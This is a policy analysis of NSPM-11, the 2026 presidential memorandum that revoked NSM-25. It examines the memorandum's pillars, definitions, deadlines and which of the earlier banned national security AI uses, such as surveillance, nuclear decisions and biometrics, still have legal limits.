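More generally, the administration could argue that compliance burdens small offices most, because some of the work is the same whatever an office's size. Under ICD 505, an office with no AI specialists still had to assess, register and periodically audit any AI it adopted. The argument is plausible, but not all of that burden came from the Biden rules. The 2022 law had already required each intelligence agency to put a senior official in charge of AI, and the Treasury office had done so before NSM-25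 appeared.

### Adoption while the rules were in force

NSM-25 did not prevent the Pentagon from buying advanced AI on a large scale. By July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts to four developers of leading models: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In May 2026, a month before Trump cancelled NSM-25, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks. The White House called this a "historic step" and, in the same fact sheet, said NSM-25 had burdened adoption. Breaking Defense reported in June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Claude Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model.

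Officials could still have wanted the agencies to move faster. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described a growing view inside the White House that the security agencies were too slow to adopt the newest models, even as those models improved and China tried to copy them. It is also hard to tell from eight agreements how many people use the tools or how long approval took. Some of the speed may have come from Hegseth's January 2026 order to remove barriers.

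It is also hard to tell from the contracts whether Biden's rules slowed agencies down. A chatbot that summarises documents or drafts emails would not normally have counted as a high-impact use, so the Framework did not require the twelve checks for it. Any delays would have affected systems such as the traveller-screening tool described earlier, and agencies disclose least about those systems. Some offices may also have bought AI quickly because they ignored the rules, in which case the rules would not have slowed those offices down or protected anyone.

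It is hard to blame NSM-25 for the dependence on single vendors that the White House complained about. As CSIS explained in 2024, Biden had directed agencies to change their contracting so that private AI companies could contribute more easily, and to improve their hiring of AI specialists. CSIS warned that contracting and hiring were familiar obstacles that agencies had struggled to remove before. In NSPM-11 Trump returned to the same problems and ordered faster purchasing from multiple vendors, a plan for more computing power and greater use of special hiring powers. These orders address barriers that the auditors had found, but they provide no new money.

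The phrase "ideological mandates" is vaguer. Its most likely targets are the ban on unlawful discrimination and the required check for bias. The ban repeated existing law. The bias check would have taken staff time, but agencies would also have relied on it to learn whether a screening tool kept making mistakes about passengers from one country.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Michael Horowitz dismissed the "burdened" line as one of the "typical White House rhetorical flourishes" and saw more continuity than change in the policy itself. He had served in Biden's Pentagon, so he was not a neutral judge. His co-contributor Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, viewed NSPM-11 more favorably. But Nguyen praised it for requiring both speed and safeguards, and did not argue that Biden's checks had slowed agencies down.

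No public study appears to have isolated the effect of the 2024 rules on the speed of AI adoption. The closest evidence is civilian agencies' experience with similar checks. FedScoop found that most of their published inventories did not mention waivers. In one of the few waivers in use, the Energy Department had waived independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that drew lessons from document searches. If the checks had been crippling, agencies would probably have asked to skip them more often, but an agency also doesn't need a waiver if it has not started the checks or has avoided labelling its systems high-impact.

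The security agencies' waiver totals would have been more direct evidence. A large number of waivers granted because the checks were obstructing critical operations would have supported Trump's claim, but the White House cited no such figure when it cancelled the rules.

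## What does NSPM-11 order, and what did it change at once?

NSPM-11 is about six pages long, and most of it consists of tasks for other officials. Trump set out a general policy under four "pillars" and cancelled NSM-25 in a single sentence. He also set eleven tasks with deadlines of 90 or 120 days and a few more with no deadline. The policy and the cancellation took effect when he signed on 5 June 2026, but agencies had to wait for most of the details needed to apply the policy to a particular system.

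### The four pillars

Under the adoption pillar, agencies must look for missions where AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced commercial models widely available to their staff "without delay". The White House did not define an unnecessary barrier. An official who found the 2024 Framework's twelve checks too slow could therefore cite the phrase as a reason not to bring them back, even if colleagues thought the checks were necessary.

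Under the adaptation pillar, agencies should normally adapt commercial or open-source AI products, from small suppliers as well as large ones. If security or the mission rules that out, an agency may customise a product or build its own, and should share the result with other agencies where possible.

For assurance, agencies must ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", operates within law and policy, and is tested and evaluated. They must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

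The accountability pillar contains the memorandum's only list of forbidden purposes. Agencies may not develop or use "American AI technologies" to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. Read literally, the ban does not cover foreign open-source models. The gap is probably accidental, because the White House made the same promise about AI in general in its fact sheet. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance.

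Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) told the law firm's clients that agencies would probably turn the pillars into contract requirements. Until they do, the pillars bind agencies but not their suppliers.

### What the definitions require

Two of the four qualities in the assurance pillar, reliability and robustness, are familiar from engineering. Reliability is a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is its ability to keep performing when conditions change, including under conditions its designers didn't intend.

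Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". For a language model, this might mean retraining it to rank intelligence reports by urgency. The definition does not specify whose objectives. Vinh Nguyen, in his paired assessment with Horowitz, takes steerability to mean "steerable to the commander's intent", which fits the rest of the memorandum. Steerability does little to protect the people an agency uses the system on, because a steerable system will follow a harmful objective as readily as a good one.

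Controllability means people can watch how a system runs and what it produces, and can correct it when necessary. This is the closest the public text comes to a general rule on human control, but it is looser than the word "controllability" suggests. It does not require anyone to approve an output before it takes effect, and it sets no deadline for corrections. Suppose officials review the traveller-screening tool's results once a month, notice that it wrongly flags passengers from one country, and fix the fault. The tool would meet the definition even if border officers had already turned away hundreds of innocent people. Nguyen describes the standard as requiring a system to be "severable the moment it goes wrong", which is stricter than the text.

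The chain of command is a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control to accomplish "a lawful objective". The word "individuals" implies that software cannot hold a place in the chain, so some person must answer for what the software does. But the definition sets no minimum level of supervision, so a general who is answerable for ten thousand automated decisions a day and has looked at none of them is still in the chain of command.

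NSPM-11 does not define "surveillance", "unauthorized" or "ideological bias". It defines "AI security" but not "AI safety". The Biden White House (2024) had defined both in NSM-25, using "AI security" to mean the protection of AI systems from attack and theft, and "AI safety" to mean ways to limit harm to people and society from misuse, accidents and unintended behaviour. NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response", a term that appears nowhere else in the public text. The definition may be left over from a draft, or officials may have wanted it for the classified annex.

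### What ended on the day of signing

Trump did not include a clause in NSPM-11 to keep the old checks in force until new ones were ready. Vought had avoided such a gap for civilian agencies in 2025 by putting his new rules in the same memorandum that replaced the old ones.

On 4 June, an agency that wanted to start using the traveller tool had to complete a risk assessment, a realistic test, a bias check and the rest of the twelve practices, or get a written waiver for any it skipped. By 6 June, the president no longer required these steps by name. The tool still had to be lawful, and the agency still had to test it under the assurance pillar. But the president no longer specified what the tests had to show, or when a bad result should stop the agency from using the tool.

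Several continuing programmes also lost their presidential mandate, because NSPM-11 repeats none of the following duties from NSM-25. The AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, had to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release and report its findings every year. The National Security Agency (NSA) had to develop rapid classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks, and the Energy Department had to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. The chief AI officers of eleven agencies had to meet in a coordination group, and departments had to report to the president annually for at least five years.

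Agencies could continue much of this work under their own authority, because Trump had withdrawn an instruction but had not banned the work. He had also arranged separately for new models to be tested, in an executive order issued three days earlier, on 2 June. Under that order, as Klare (2026) describes in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the NSA decides which models count as advanced and sets up a way for developers to submit them voluntarily for government review before release.

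### What is "associated guidance"?

The phrase almost certainly covers the 2024 Framework, although Trump did not name it. The White House called the Framework "the associated framework" in NSM-25, and it would make little sense to keep it while ordering a new governance policy on the same subject.

It is less clear what happened to the rules agencies had written for themselves. In NSM-25, Biden ordered the heads of seven departments and the Director of National Intelligence to issue, within 180 days, their own guidance on AI in national security systems, in line with the Framework. He also told the NSA's director to issue minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI in those systems. Both kinds of guidance existed because of NSM-25, so in ordinary English both are associated with it.

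Events in 2025 give this broad reading some support. When Trump revoked Biden's general order on AI, he left open what would happen to the measures agencies had taken under it. The extra words in NSPM-11 look like an attempt to avoid the same problem. But the broad reading would awkwardly mean that NSPM-11 cancelled the cybersecurity guidance on the same day that Trump called for "rigorous security".

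Section 3(e), however, suggests that agencies' own rules remain in force until agency heads revise them. It orders agencies to update "all relevant policies and guidance" once the new government-wide rules are out, and there would be less to update if section 3(f) had already cancelled the agencies' rules. This is not decisive, because agencies also have older AI policies that were not based on NSM-25.

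The difference matters for the intelligence agencies' directive, ICD 505, which cites a 2022 statute but also requires agencies to apply NSM-25 and the Framework. On the narrow reading, the directive stayed in force and still referred agencies to two cancelled documents. On the broad reading, the whole directive was cancelled, including parts such as the model registry that did not come from the Framework. A cautious agency lawyer would probably tell staff to follow the directive, except for any steps that depended on the cancelled documents, until the current director changed it. NSPM-11 preserves agency heads' legal authority, so a head who wanted to keep the old checks could also have reissued them as the agency's own.

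Other documents have a weaker connection to NSM-25. In a footnote to the Framework, the Biden White House recommended the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence community's ethics framework and a risk management guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian standards body. Agencies had produced all three before NSM-25, so cancelling that memorandum probably did not cancel them.

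### The calendar

The 90-day tasks were due on 3 September 2026 and the 120-day tasks on 3 October.

| Due | Task | Responsible office |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Secretary of War |
| 3 September | Issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems | CNSS and the budget office's director |
| 3 September | Issue a classified annex | None named |
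| 3 September | Write a roadmap for access to advanced computing | The president's science and technology adviser and the budget office's director |
| 3 October | Revise procurement to bring in advanced models quickly from several vendors | Secretary of War, Director of National Intelligence, heads of agencies with intelligence units |
| 3 October | Form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI | Secretaries of War and Energy, Director of National Intelligence, NSA director |
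| 3 October | Start joint exchanges of data and models | Secretaries of War and Energy, Director of National Intelligence, NSA director |
| 3 October | Start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Director of the Office of Personnel Management |
| 3 October | Develop and introduce an AI training curriculum | Director of National Intelligence and Secretary of War |
| 3 October | Develop a joint strategy for AI risk management, with baseline security practices | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War, NSA director |
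| 3 October | Submit standard test and evaluation methods to the White House | Secretary of War, through the NSA director, and Director of National Intelligence |

Other orders have no deadline, including those to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, collect intelligence on foreign AI, and use special hiring powers. The calendar in Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) wrongly gives the contract order a 90-day deadline and puts the computing roadmap among the 120-day tasks.

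Some deadlines required only a start. Officials had to "initiate" the data exchanges and "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve of experts, and the test methods had only to reach the White House for review. They could have met every October deadline without publishing anything, so public silence is weak evidence of delay. Four of the tasks are particularly hard to follow from outside:

- No public report that the White House has issued the classified annex has come to light. Trump described its subject only as "sensitive national security issues", and officials could have issued it without an announcement. NSM-25's own classified annex was part of that memorandum and so ended with it.
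- The computing roadmap, which should include plans for high-security computing facilities and an AI test range, has left at least one later public trace. According to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*, a cybersecurity memorandum that Trump signed later in June coordinates with the roadmap. It is unconfirmed whether officials finished it.
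- The outcome of the procurement review is also unconfirmed. Agencies could have made many of the changes through internal instructions.
- It is unconfirmed whether the exchanges of data and models have begun. They are meant to work across "multiple enclaves", or separately secured networks, where outsiders would be unlikely to see them.

The reserve of outside experts is new, and few details are available. Crowell & Moring asked on what terms the government would use private companies' staff and proprietary knowledge, and whether contractors would feel obliged to take part. Small Wars Journal expected problems with security clearances, intellectual property and competition from private-sector pay.

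### Claims that the public text does not support

Some press accounts credit NSPM-11 with provisions that are not in its public text. The best known is a waiver for Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that the NSA was using. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* first describes Mythos as a model "for which the memo allows a waiver", but later notes that the memorandum names no company. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) later stated without qualification that NSPM-11 "includes a waiver for Claude Mythos". In the memorandum, Trump allowed agency heads to create a process for granting exceptions of up to a year to the order on ending contracts. The NSA's use of Mythos might qualify for an exception, but the memorandum does not grant one.

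Modern Diplomacy also reported that agencies would see new models up to 30 days before the public. NSPM-11 contains no such provision, and the article may have confused the memorandum with the executive order of 2 June. The article also said that the new rules on autonomous weapons were in the classified annex. The White House ordered the annex and the update of Directive 3000.09, which covers those weapons, in separate paragraphs without linking them. The existing directive is public.

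### Continuity, speed or fewer guardrails?

Experts and campaign groups have described NSPM-11 in almost opposite ways, partly because they compare it with different things. Klare sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" and treats the passage on test and evaluation as a departure from earlier guidance, but he is comparing it with Trump's own statements of 2025, which emphasised removing regulatory barriers. NSM-25 had already required agencies to test high-impact AI before using it.

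Michael Horowitz's view that there is more continuity than change fits the memorandum's aims well. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, likewise told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break". Besides his orders on contracting and hiring, Biden had also ordered agencies to approve AI faster and review their guidance every year. NSM-25 had already placed military AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control", although the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz contrasts Trump's reliance on the military chain of command with "external regulators".

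Much less of the binding detail carried over. NSM-25 required the Framework, and any successor to it, to include prohibited uses, minimum checks, an inventory and protection for whistleblowers. Trump asked only for "an appropriate policy" with "implementation and reporting requirements", consistent with the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". The officials writing the policy could restore all of the old safeguards or very few.

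Nguyen argues that the administration treats speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". The four pillars do require both, but Trump did not say which takes priority if they conflict. The timing favoured speed, since agencies were to provide the newest models "without delay" from June, while the standard test methods were not due at the White House until October. The tests also have a narrow stated purpose, to assure a system's confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. A screening tool could do well on all five and still make far more mistakes about one ethnic group than another.

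In NSM-25, Biden's White House expressly left the evaluation of AI for the government's national security uses to the agencies that wanted to use it. The AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, tested models for dangers to the public. Nguyen therefore also overstates the difference from Biden's approach when he writes that the old framework sent the testing of advanced models through NIST and that Trump has brought testing in-house.

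Trump removed the old checks before anyone had written replacements. Small Wars Journal describes the memorandum as a shift from "cautious governance first" to "speed of adoption first", which fairly describes what happened to the checks but overstates Biden's caution. Biden also wanted faster adoption, and he left most everyday uses of AI outside the compulsory checks.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) gave the bleakest assessment. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the White House of paying "lip service" to civil liberties and finds no replacement for the Framework in NSPM-11. That finding was accurate on the day of signing, but EPIC did not discuss the governance policy that Trump had ordered for September. The policy could replace the Framework, although nothing in the order guarantees that it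 will protect rights as the Framework did. By contrast, Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the memorandum on behalf of another campaign group, Americans for Responsible Innovation.

EPIC also objected to the phrase "American citizens", which the White House used when describing the privacy laws that agencies must respect. Many of those protections extend to other people in the United States, such as permanent residents. A memorandum cannot take away constitutional or statutory rights, but the wording could mislead a commander about whose privacy to protect.

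Both critics and sympathisers noticed that enforcement is weak. Horowitz warned that human accountability works only if the people in charge respect institutional checks, and he doubted that many people would trust this White House to do so. Small Wars Journal pointed out that Trump created no oversight body or reporting duty for the limits on censorship, bias and surveillance. He did create a reporting duty for contracts. An agency head who makes an exception for a company that has repeatedly acted against the new policy must report the exception in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days, and may not delegate the report.

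## Which of the nine banned uses are still banned?

None of the old bans appears word for word in NSPM-11. Casualty estimation belongs with the weapons rules. Of the other eight subjects, NSPM-11 deals directly with only two, surveillance and speech.

Agencies still face limits in most of these areas because the Framework often repeated rules from the Constitution, statutes or older policies, which Trump's rescission did not affect. The bans on reading people's emotions and on inferring traits such as religion from biometric data had much less basis in such rules. The governance policy due in September could restore any of the eight bans, but no published version has been found.

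| Old ban | In NSPM-11's own words | Limits from elsewhere | Position now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking people solely for exercising their rights | A bar on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" | Constitution, privacy and surveillance statutes, intelligence rules | Partly survives, mainly for Americans |
| Unlawfully suppressing speech or access to a lawyer | A bar on censoring speech; nothing on lawyers | Constitution, a 2022 order on signals intelligence | Survives |
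| Unlawful discrimination | Only a general duty to respect civil liberties | Constitution, civil rights statutes | Survives as general law |
| Reading emotions | Nothing specific | General law, which covers few cases | Specific ban ended |
| Inferring traits from biometrics alone | Nothing specific | Discrimination law, which mostly limits acting on the result | Specific ban ended |
| Final immigration decisions | Nothing specific | Immigration statutes that give decisions to officers and judges | Mostly survives |
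| AI-only intelligence reports without a warning | Nothing specific | Intelligence directives on sources and analysis | Partly survives |
| Removing humans from nuclear decisions | Nothing specific | A statutory statement of policy, nuclear policy, a US-China statement | Survives mainly as policy |

### Surveillance and the word "unlawful"

Biden's ban prohibited agencies from using AI to profile, target or track people solely because they exercised their rights, even if the agency had obtained the data lawfully. Trump's ban depends on whether the conduct is legal, whatever the reason for it. It would cover an analyst who used AI to read a former partner's emails. Biden's ban would not have, but that conduct was already illegal.

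Suppose a Pentagon intelligence office has bought location data from phone apps and asks a language model to list everyone who attended a rally against immigration raids. Under the Framework, the office would have needed a reason for the list other than attendance at the rally. Its lawyers would ask under NSPM-11 whether analysing data the office already owns counts as "surveillance" and, if so, which law forbids it.

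Older rules would still impose some limits. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal records describing how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions that include authorised law enforcement. It lets those people sue over some violations, which the Framework never did. The Pentagon's 2016 manual for intelligence units forbade collecting information on Americans solely to monitor First Amendment activity. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a judge cannot treat an American as a foreign agent solely because of such activity.

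These rules already prohibited much of what the old ban covered before Biden wrote it, and two of them depend on the same word, "solely". An office that could point to a suspected foreign link could argue that it was allowed to make the list under either president.

Foreigners have less protection. In October 2022 Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which forbade agencies to collect signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) in order to suppress dissent, restrict access to a lawyer, or disadvantage people because of traits such as race or religion. These bans protect foreigners as well as Americans. Trump did not cancel the order in NSPM-11 or in either of his early lists of revocations. But the order would not cover the bought location data, because buying data from a broker is not signals intelligence.

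### Data that agencies buy

The Supreme Court has limited the government's power to force companies to hand over location data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant for seven days of a person's phone location history. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in the same month that Trump signed NSPM-11, it extended that reasoning to much shorter periods. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, by a writer from the Brennan Center, explains how agencies avoid the warrant requirement by buying the data from brokers. The agencies argue that *Carpenter* applies when the government compels a company to disclose records, not when it buys them.

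The known purchases are large. U.S. Special Operations Command bought access to location data from apps including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly paid for access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes people's browsing history. The Pentagon acknowledges buying commercial data but has not disclosed how much. It does not count these purchases as mass domestic surveillance.

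A 2024 policy for the intelligence agencies calls for extra protection of "sensitive" commercial data, but each agency decides which data qualify. Officials consider whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information or shows the "pattern of life" of more than a few people. The policy does not automatically classify location data as sensitive. Agencies also choose which safeguards to apply, such as restricting access or deleting Americans' details.

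AI makes the same data more revealing. Older software usually linked records through a shared identifier, such as a name or phone number. According to Just Security, researchers have used language models to match pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and to identify some participants in a set of redacted interviews. Models can also infer people's political views from writing that never states them. An analyst could therefore ask a model which people in a dataset were likely to attend a protest.

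This is the largest gap left by the word "unlawful". Courts have mostly considered how the government gets data, while the new risk comes from what it can infer from data it has lawfully bought. If both the purchase and the analysis are lawful, NSPM-11 adds no restriction. Better models would not remove the concern, because although they might put fewer people on the list by mistake, they would also be better at finding the protesters.

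### Foreign intelligence that includes Americans

Agencies also hold Americans' messages that they collected while watching foreigners. Section 702 of FISA let the government target foreigners abroad, with the help of American communications companies, without a separate court order for each target. If a target exchanged emails with someone in Ohio, the government could collect both people's emails.

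The National Security Agency had almost 350,000 targets in 2025 and has refused to count the Americans whose messages it collects, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. The FBI has searched databases containing this material millions of times for information about Americans. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees this surveillance, found "persistent and widespread" violations of the search rules. FBI staff had looked up political donors and people arrested during protests.

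The programme also has defenders. More than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, according to government figures reported by Michigan Public (2026). The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that a warrant requirement would make collection harder, "if not impossible". It also objects when critics call the programme "warrantless", because the word suggests that the government is evading the Constitution.

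Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, a week after Trump signed NSPM-11, but the surveillance remained lawful. Court orders already in effect continue until they run out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Lawmakers and congressional aides said that in March the court had approved another year of collection. Although EPIC wants surveillance reform, its *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026) also puts the end date at March 2027. Congress had still not renewed the provision by 18 November, when Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, described an effort to revive it through the annual defence bill.

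If Congress does not renew Section 702, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target once the existing approval expires, and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The same collection could therefore be lawful in February 2027 and unlawful that summer, even if NSPM-11 does not change.

The executive branch might also try to authorise some of it by executive order. On 6 June, two Republican Senate committee chairs urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft such an order, "if necessary", to fill the gap.

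Courts also disagree about what agencies may do with messages they already hold. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* describes a 2019 federal appeals court opinion that supported treating a search for an American's messages as a separate Fourth Amendment search, which may require a warrant. A trial judge in New York agreed in December 2024, but the surveillance court has rejected the argument. Whether an agency may lawfully use AI to run such searches could therefore depend on which court's reasoning it follows, and NSPM-11 does not specify one.

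### Executive Order 12333

Most intelligence collection outside FISA takes place under Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981. It allows agencies to collect communications in bulk overseas without naming a target, and no court supervises this collection. In one programme, the National Security Agency recorded almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days, which could have included calls from Americans. NSPM-11's bar does not affect such a programme if officials have authorised it under the order.

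Agencies protect Americans in this material mainly through rules on how staff handle it. They must normally delete information about Americans after five years, hide their names in reports, and limit searches. Just Security argues that language models weaken all these protections:

- **Deletion.** Agencies can keep information longer if a senior official agrees that it has intelligence value. A model could write justifications faster than an official could properly examine them.
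- **Hidden names.** An analyst who wants to know the identity behind a label such as "USP1" must make a formal request. A model might work it out from other details, without a request or an obvious record.
- **Searches.** Under Section 702, extra limits apply when an analyst searches for a particular American by name, email address or similar identifier. A model asked who is organising a protest could find that person without anyone typing an identifier.

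An agency could argue that each of these practices complies with the rules as written. According to the same article, Biden's Framework did not address this problem either, so Trump's rescission did not create it. But the Framework's risk checks applied even to lawful high-impact tools, so they at least gave agencies a chance to notice the problem.

The executive branch can also change the boundary, because it writes the rules under Executive Order 12333 and a president can amend the order itself. In 2025 Trump issued NSPM-7, a memorandum on domestic terrorism that called for investigations of some civil society groups and their funders. His administration has also designated alleged antifa affiliates in Europe as terrorist organisations. The Brennan Center writer warns that officials could use a weak link to such a group to justify examining Americans with foreign intelligence tools. The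 Army set a precedent during the Vietnam War, when it kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. The articles do not identify a case of an agency using a language model to examine Americans on such grounds.

### EPIC's criticism and the best reply

EPIC complained that NSPM-11 gives agencies little information about how to keep their AI from violating constitutional rights and privacy law. It also objected to the phrase "American citizens" in the privacy passage. Surveillance law generally uses the wider term "U.S. persons", which also covers permanent residents and many American companies and associations.

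The wording is less of a problem in the surveillance ban itself, which covers unlawful surveillance of anyone, citizen or not, although American law gives foreigners abroad far less protection. Klare describes it as a ban on unlawful surveillance of U.S. citizens, and the White House fact sheet refers to surveillance "against the American people", but both descriptions are narrower than the memorandum.

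The best reply to EPIC combines two arguments. Nguyen, in a paired assessment with Horowitz, points out that Trump delayed the weapons rules for 90 days but drew "an immediate line" against unlawful domestic surveillance. The Pentagon's chief technology officer has argued that law and policy already prohibit mass surveillance of Americans, so no further restriction is needed. On this view, NSPM-11 does not need to repeat statutory protections, which are harder to remove than the Framework was.

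That works where a statute clearly forbids the conduct. It does not answer the objection about bought data, because that dispute is over whether the law forbids anything. Nguyen acknowledges that it is unresolved whether the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should decide what counts as lawful. He wants Congress to decide.

EPIC is right that NSPM-11 leaves agencies without practical instructions. But restoring the old ban alone would not help much, because an agency could still track a protester if it had a second reason for doing so.

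### Nuclear weapons

NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. Its definition of the chain of command implies that people must give and pass on orders, but does not require anyone to check the information that reaches the president before a decision.

Biden had taken the old ban almost directly from existing policy. In the *Nuclear Posture Review* of October 2022, the Pentagon committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment that July in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither document depended on NSM-25, so cancelling the memorandum did not cancel them. But both are statements of policy, so a later administration can depart from them without asking Congress.

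Congress put part of the principle into statute. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, declares that using AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that humans must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump cannot repeal that declaration by memorandum. But it is a statement of national policy with no penalty attached, so it is weaker than a criminal ban or a condition on funding.

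The US-China statement is even weaker as law. Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not sign a treaty or agree on a way to check compliance. The statement's value is diplomatic, since a government that openly abandoned the principle would have to explain itself to the other.

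The word "informing" is the least protected part of the old ban. Suppose an AI system misreads satellite data as a missile attack and sends the president a warning that no human has checked. The president may have only minutes to respond. This would not break the commitment made in Lima, because the president still decides. It would also satisfy the principle in the 2024 statute, because officers still carry out the order. The 2022 policy and the joint paper with Britain and France would both rule out such a system, but there is no longer a binding presidential instruction against it.

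The rescission removed the nuclear ban along with everything else in the Framework, so it is not evidence that Trump wants to automate nuclear decisions. But keeping the ban would have had few drawbacks.

### Emotions and biometrics

Under NSPM-11, agencies no longer need a "justified" reason to read emotions with AI. An interrogator who wants software to look for fear in a detainee's face and voice, for example, must still act lawfully but needs no particular justification.

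General law offers limited help. In *United States v. Dionisio* (1973), the Supreme Court reasoned that people cannot reasonably expect their face or voice to be unknown to others. Recording someone's expression in a public place is therefore hard to challenge as an unconstitutional search, although software that infers an inner state raises questions the court did not consider. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 restricts private employers' use of lie detectors, including voice stress analysers, but exempts the federal government. Other laws may protect federal staff if an emotion test amounts to a medical examination.

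Discrimination law partly substitutes for the ban on inferring traits from biometric data alone. If an agency guessed an American's religion from a photograph and refused that person a job because of it, the refusal could be illegal. The guess itself might be legal, particularly if the agency only stored it.

Foreigners abroad lose the most protection. The Framework protected any "person" from these two uses, whatever their nationality. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the U.S. Constitution. Biden's 2022 order may still protect them if the data came from signals intelligence and the agency collected them to disadvantage people because of their religion or race. It would not cover photographs soldiers took at a checkpoint.

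### Immigration and discrimination

The ban on AI making final immigration decisions has firmer support, because Congress assigned these decisions to people with particular jobs. Immigration officers inspect travellers, consular officers issue visas, and immigration judges, who must be attorneys, decide removal cases. Asylum officers must be trained in interview techniques and asylum law. An agency that let software reject an asylum claim by itself would probably violate the statute, even without the Framework.

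Congress has not required a human at every stage, though. Visitors from countries in the visa waiver programme must get permission to travel through an electronic system that Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to make "fully automated". An officer still inspects approved travellers on arrival and can refuse them admission. But someone the system refuses may never reach that inspection, and would have to apply for a visa instead.

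The traveller-screening tool described earlier shows the remaining weakness, which the old ban also had. A border officer who sees a terrorist label might refuse entry within seconds, and the decision would still legally be the officer's. The tool might also draw on foreign intelligence, since Section 702 expressly allowed searches to vet foreigners who wanted to travel to the United States.

Other law still prohibits whatever the discrimination ban covered. The Fifth Amendment limits discrimination by the federal government, and civil rights statutes protect its employees and job applicants. An agency that deliberately gave American Muslims higher risk scores because of their religion would face the same constitutional challenge as before.

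Accidental disparities are harder to challenge. Constitutional claims usually require proof that the government meant to discriminate, and so did the old ban. In April 2025, Trump told agencies to make it a low priority to enforce rules against policies that have unequal effects but no discriminatory purpose. A screening tool that made far more mistakes about one nationality might therefore be lawful, and the bias check meant to catch the problem is gone.

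### Intelligence reports written by AI

NSPM-11 has no labelling rule for reports written entirely by AI, but two older directives restrict such reports. According to Just Security, Intelligence Community Directives 203 and 206 require analysts to document where their claims come from, describe the quality of the sources, and separate what they know from what they infer. Readers must be able to find and check the sources.

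A report that a language model wrote from its training data would have difficulty meeting those standards, because the model may be unable to trace a statement to a particular document and may give a different answer when someone repeats the question. The directives are arguably stricter on such reports than the Framework, which would have allowed them with a warning label.

The two directives are less useful when a model works from a supplied set of documents and cites them. Its report could then contain genuine sources and careful language about uncertainty without telling readers that no human analyst had weighed the evidence. A minister or general might trust it too much. The intelligence agencies have directed that AI tools should let staff follow the two directives, but this doesn't require a label on machine-produced analysis. NSPM-11 has no equivalent to the old ban's protection of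 a reader's right to know that only a machine had produced the analysis.

### Censorship and "ideological bias"

NSPM-11's bar on using AI to "censor free speech" replaces part of the old ban on unlawfully suppressing or burdening speech. The new bar omits "unlawfully", so it could cover some lawful conduct. For example, an agency might use AI to find a foreign government's propaganda on social media and ask the platforms to remove it. The request may be lawful if the agency applies no pressure, but an official could still call it censorship. Reading the bar that broadly would discourage some work against foreign influence campaigns, though a narrow reading would add little to what the First Amendment already prohibits.

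In another respect the new bar is narrower. An agency can burden speech without censoring it, for example by letting journalists know that software is monitoring their contacts. The old ban covered that if the burden was unlawful. NSPM-11 would cover it, if at all, through the surveillance bar and the general duty to respect civil liberties. NSPM-11 also leaves out the right to a lawyer, which the Constitution and Biden's 2022 order on signals intelligence still protect.

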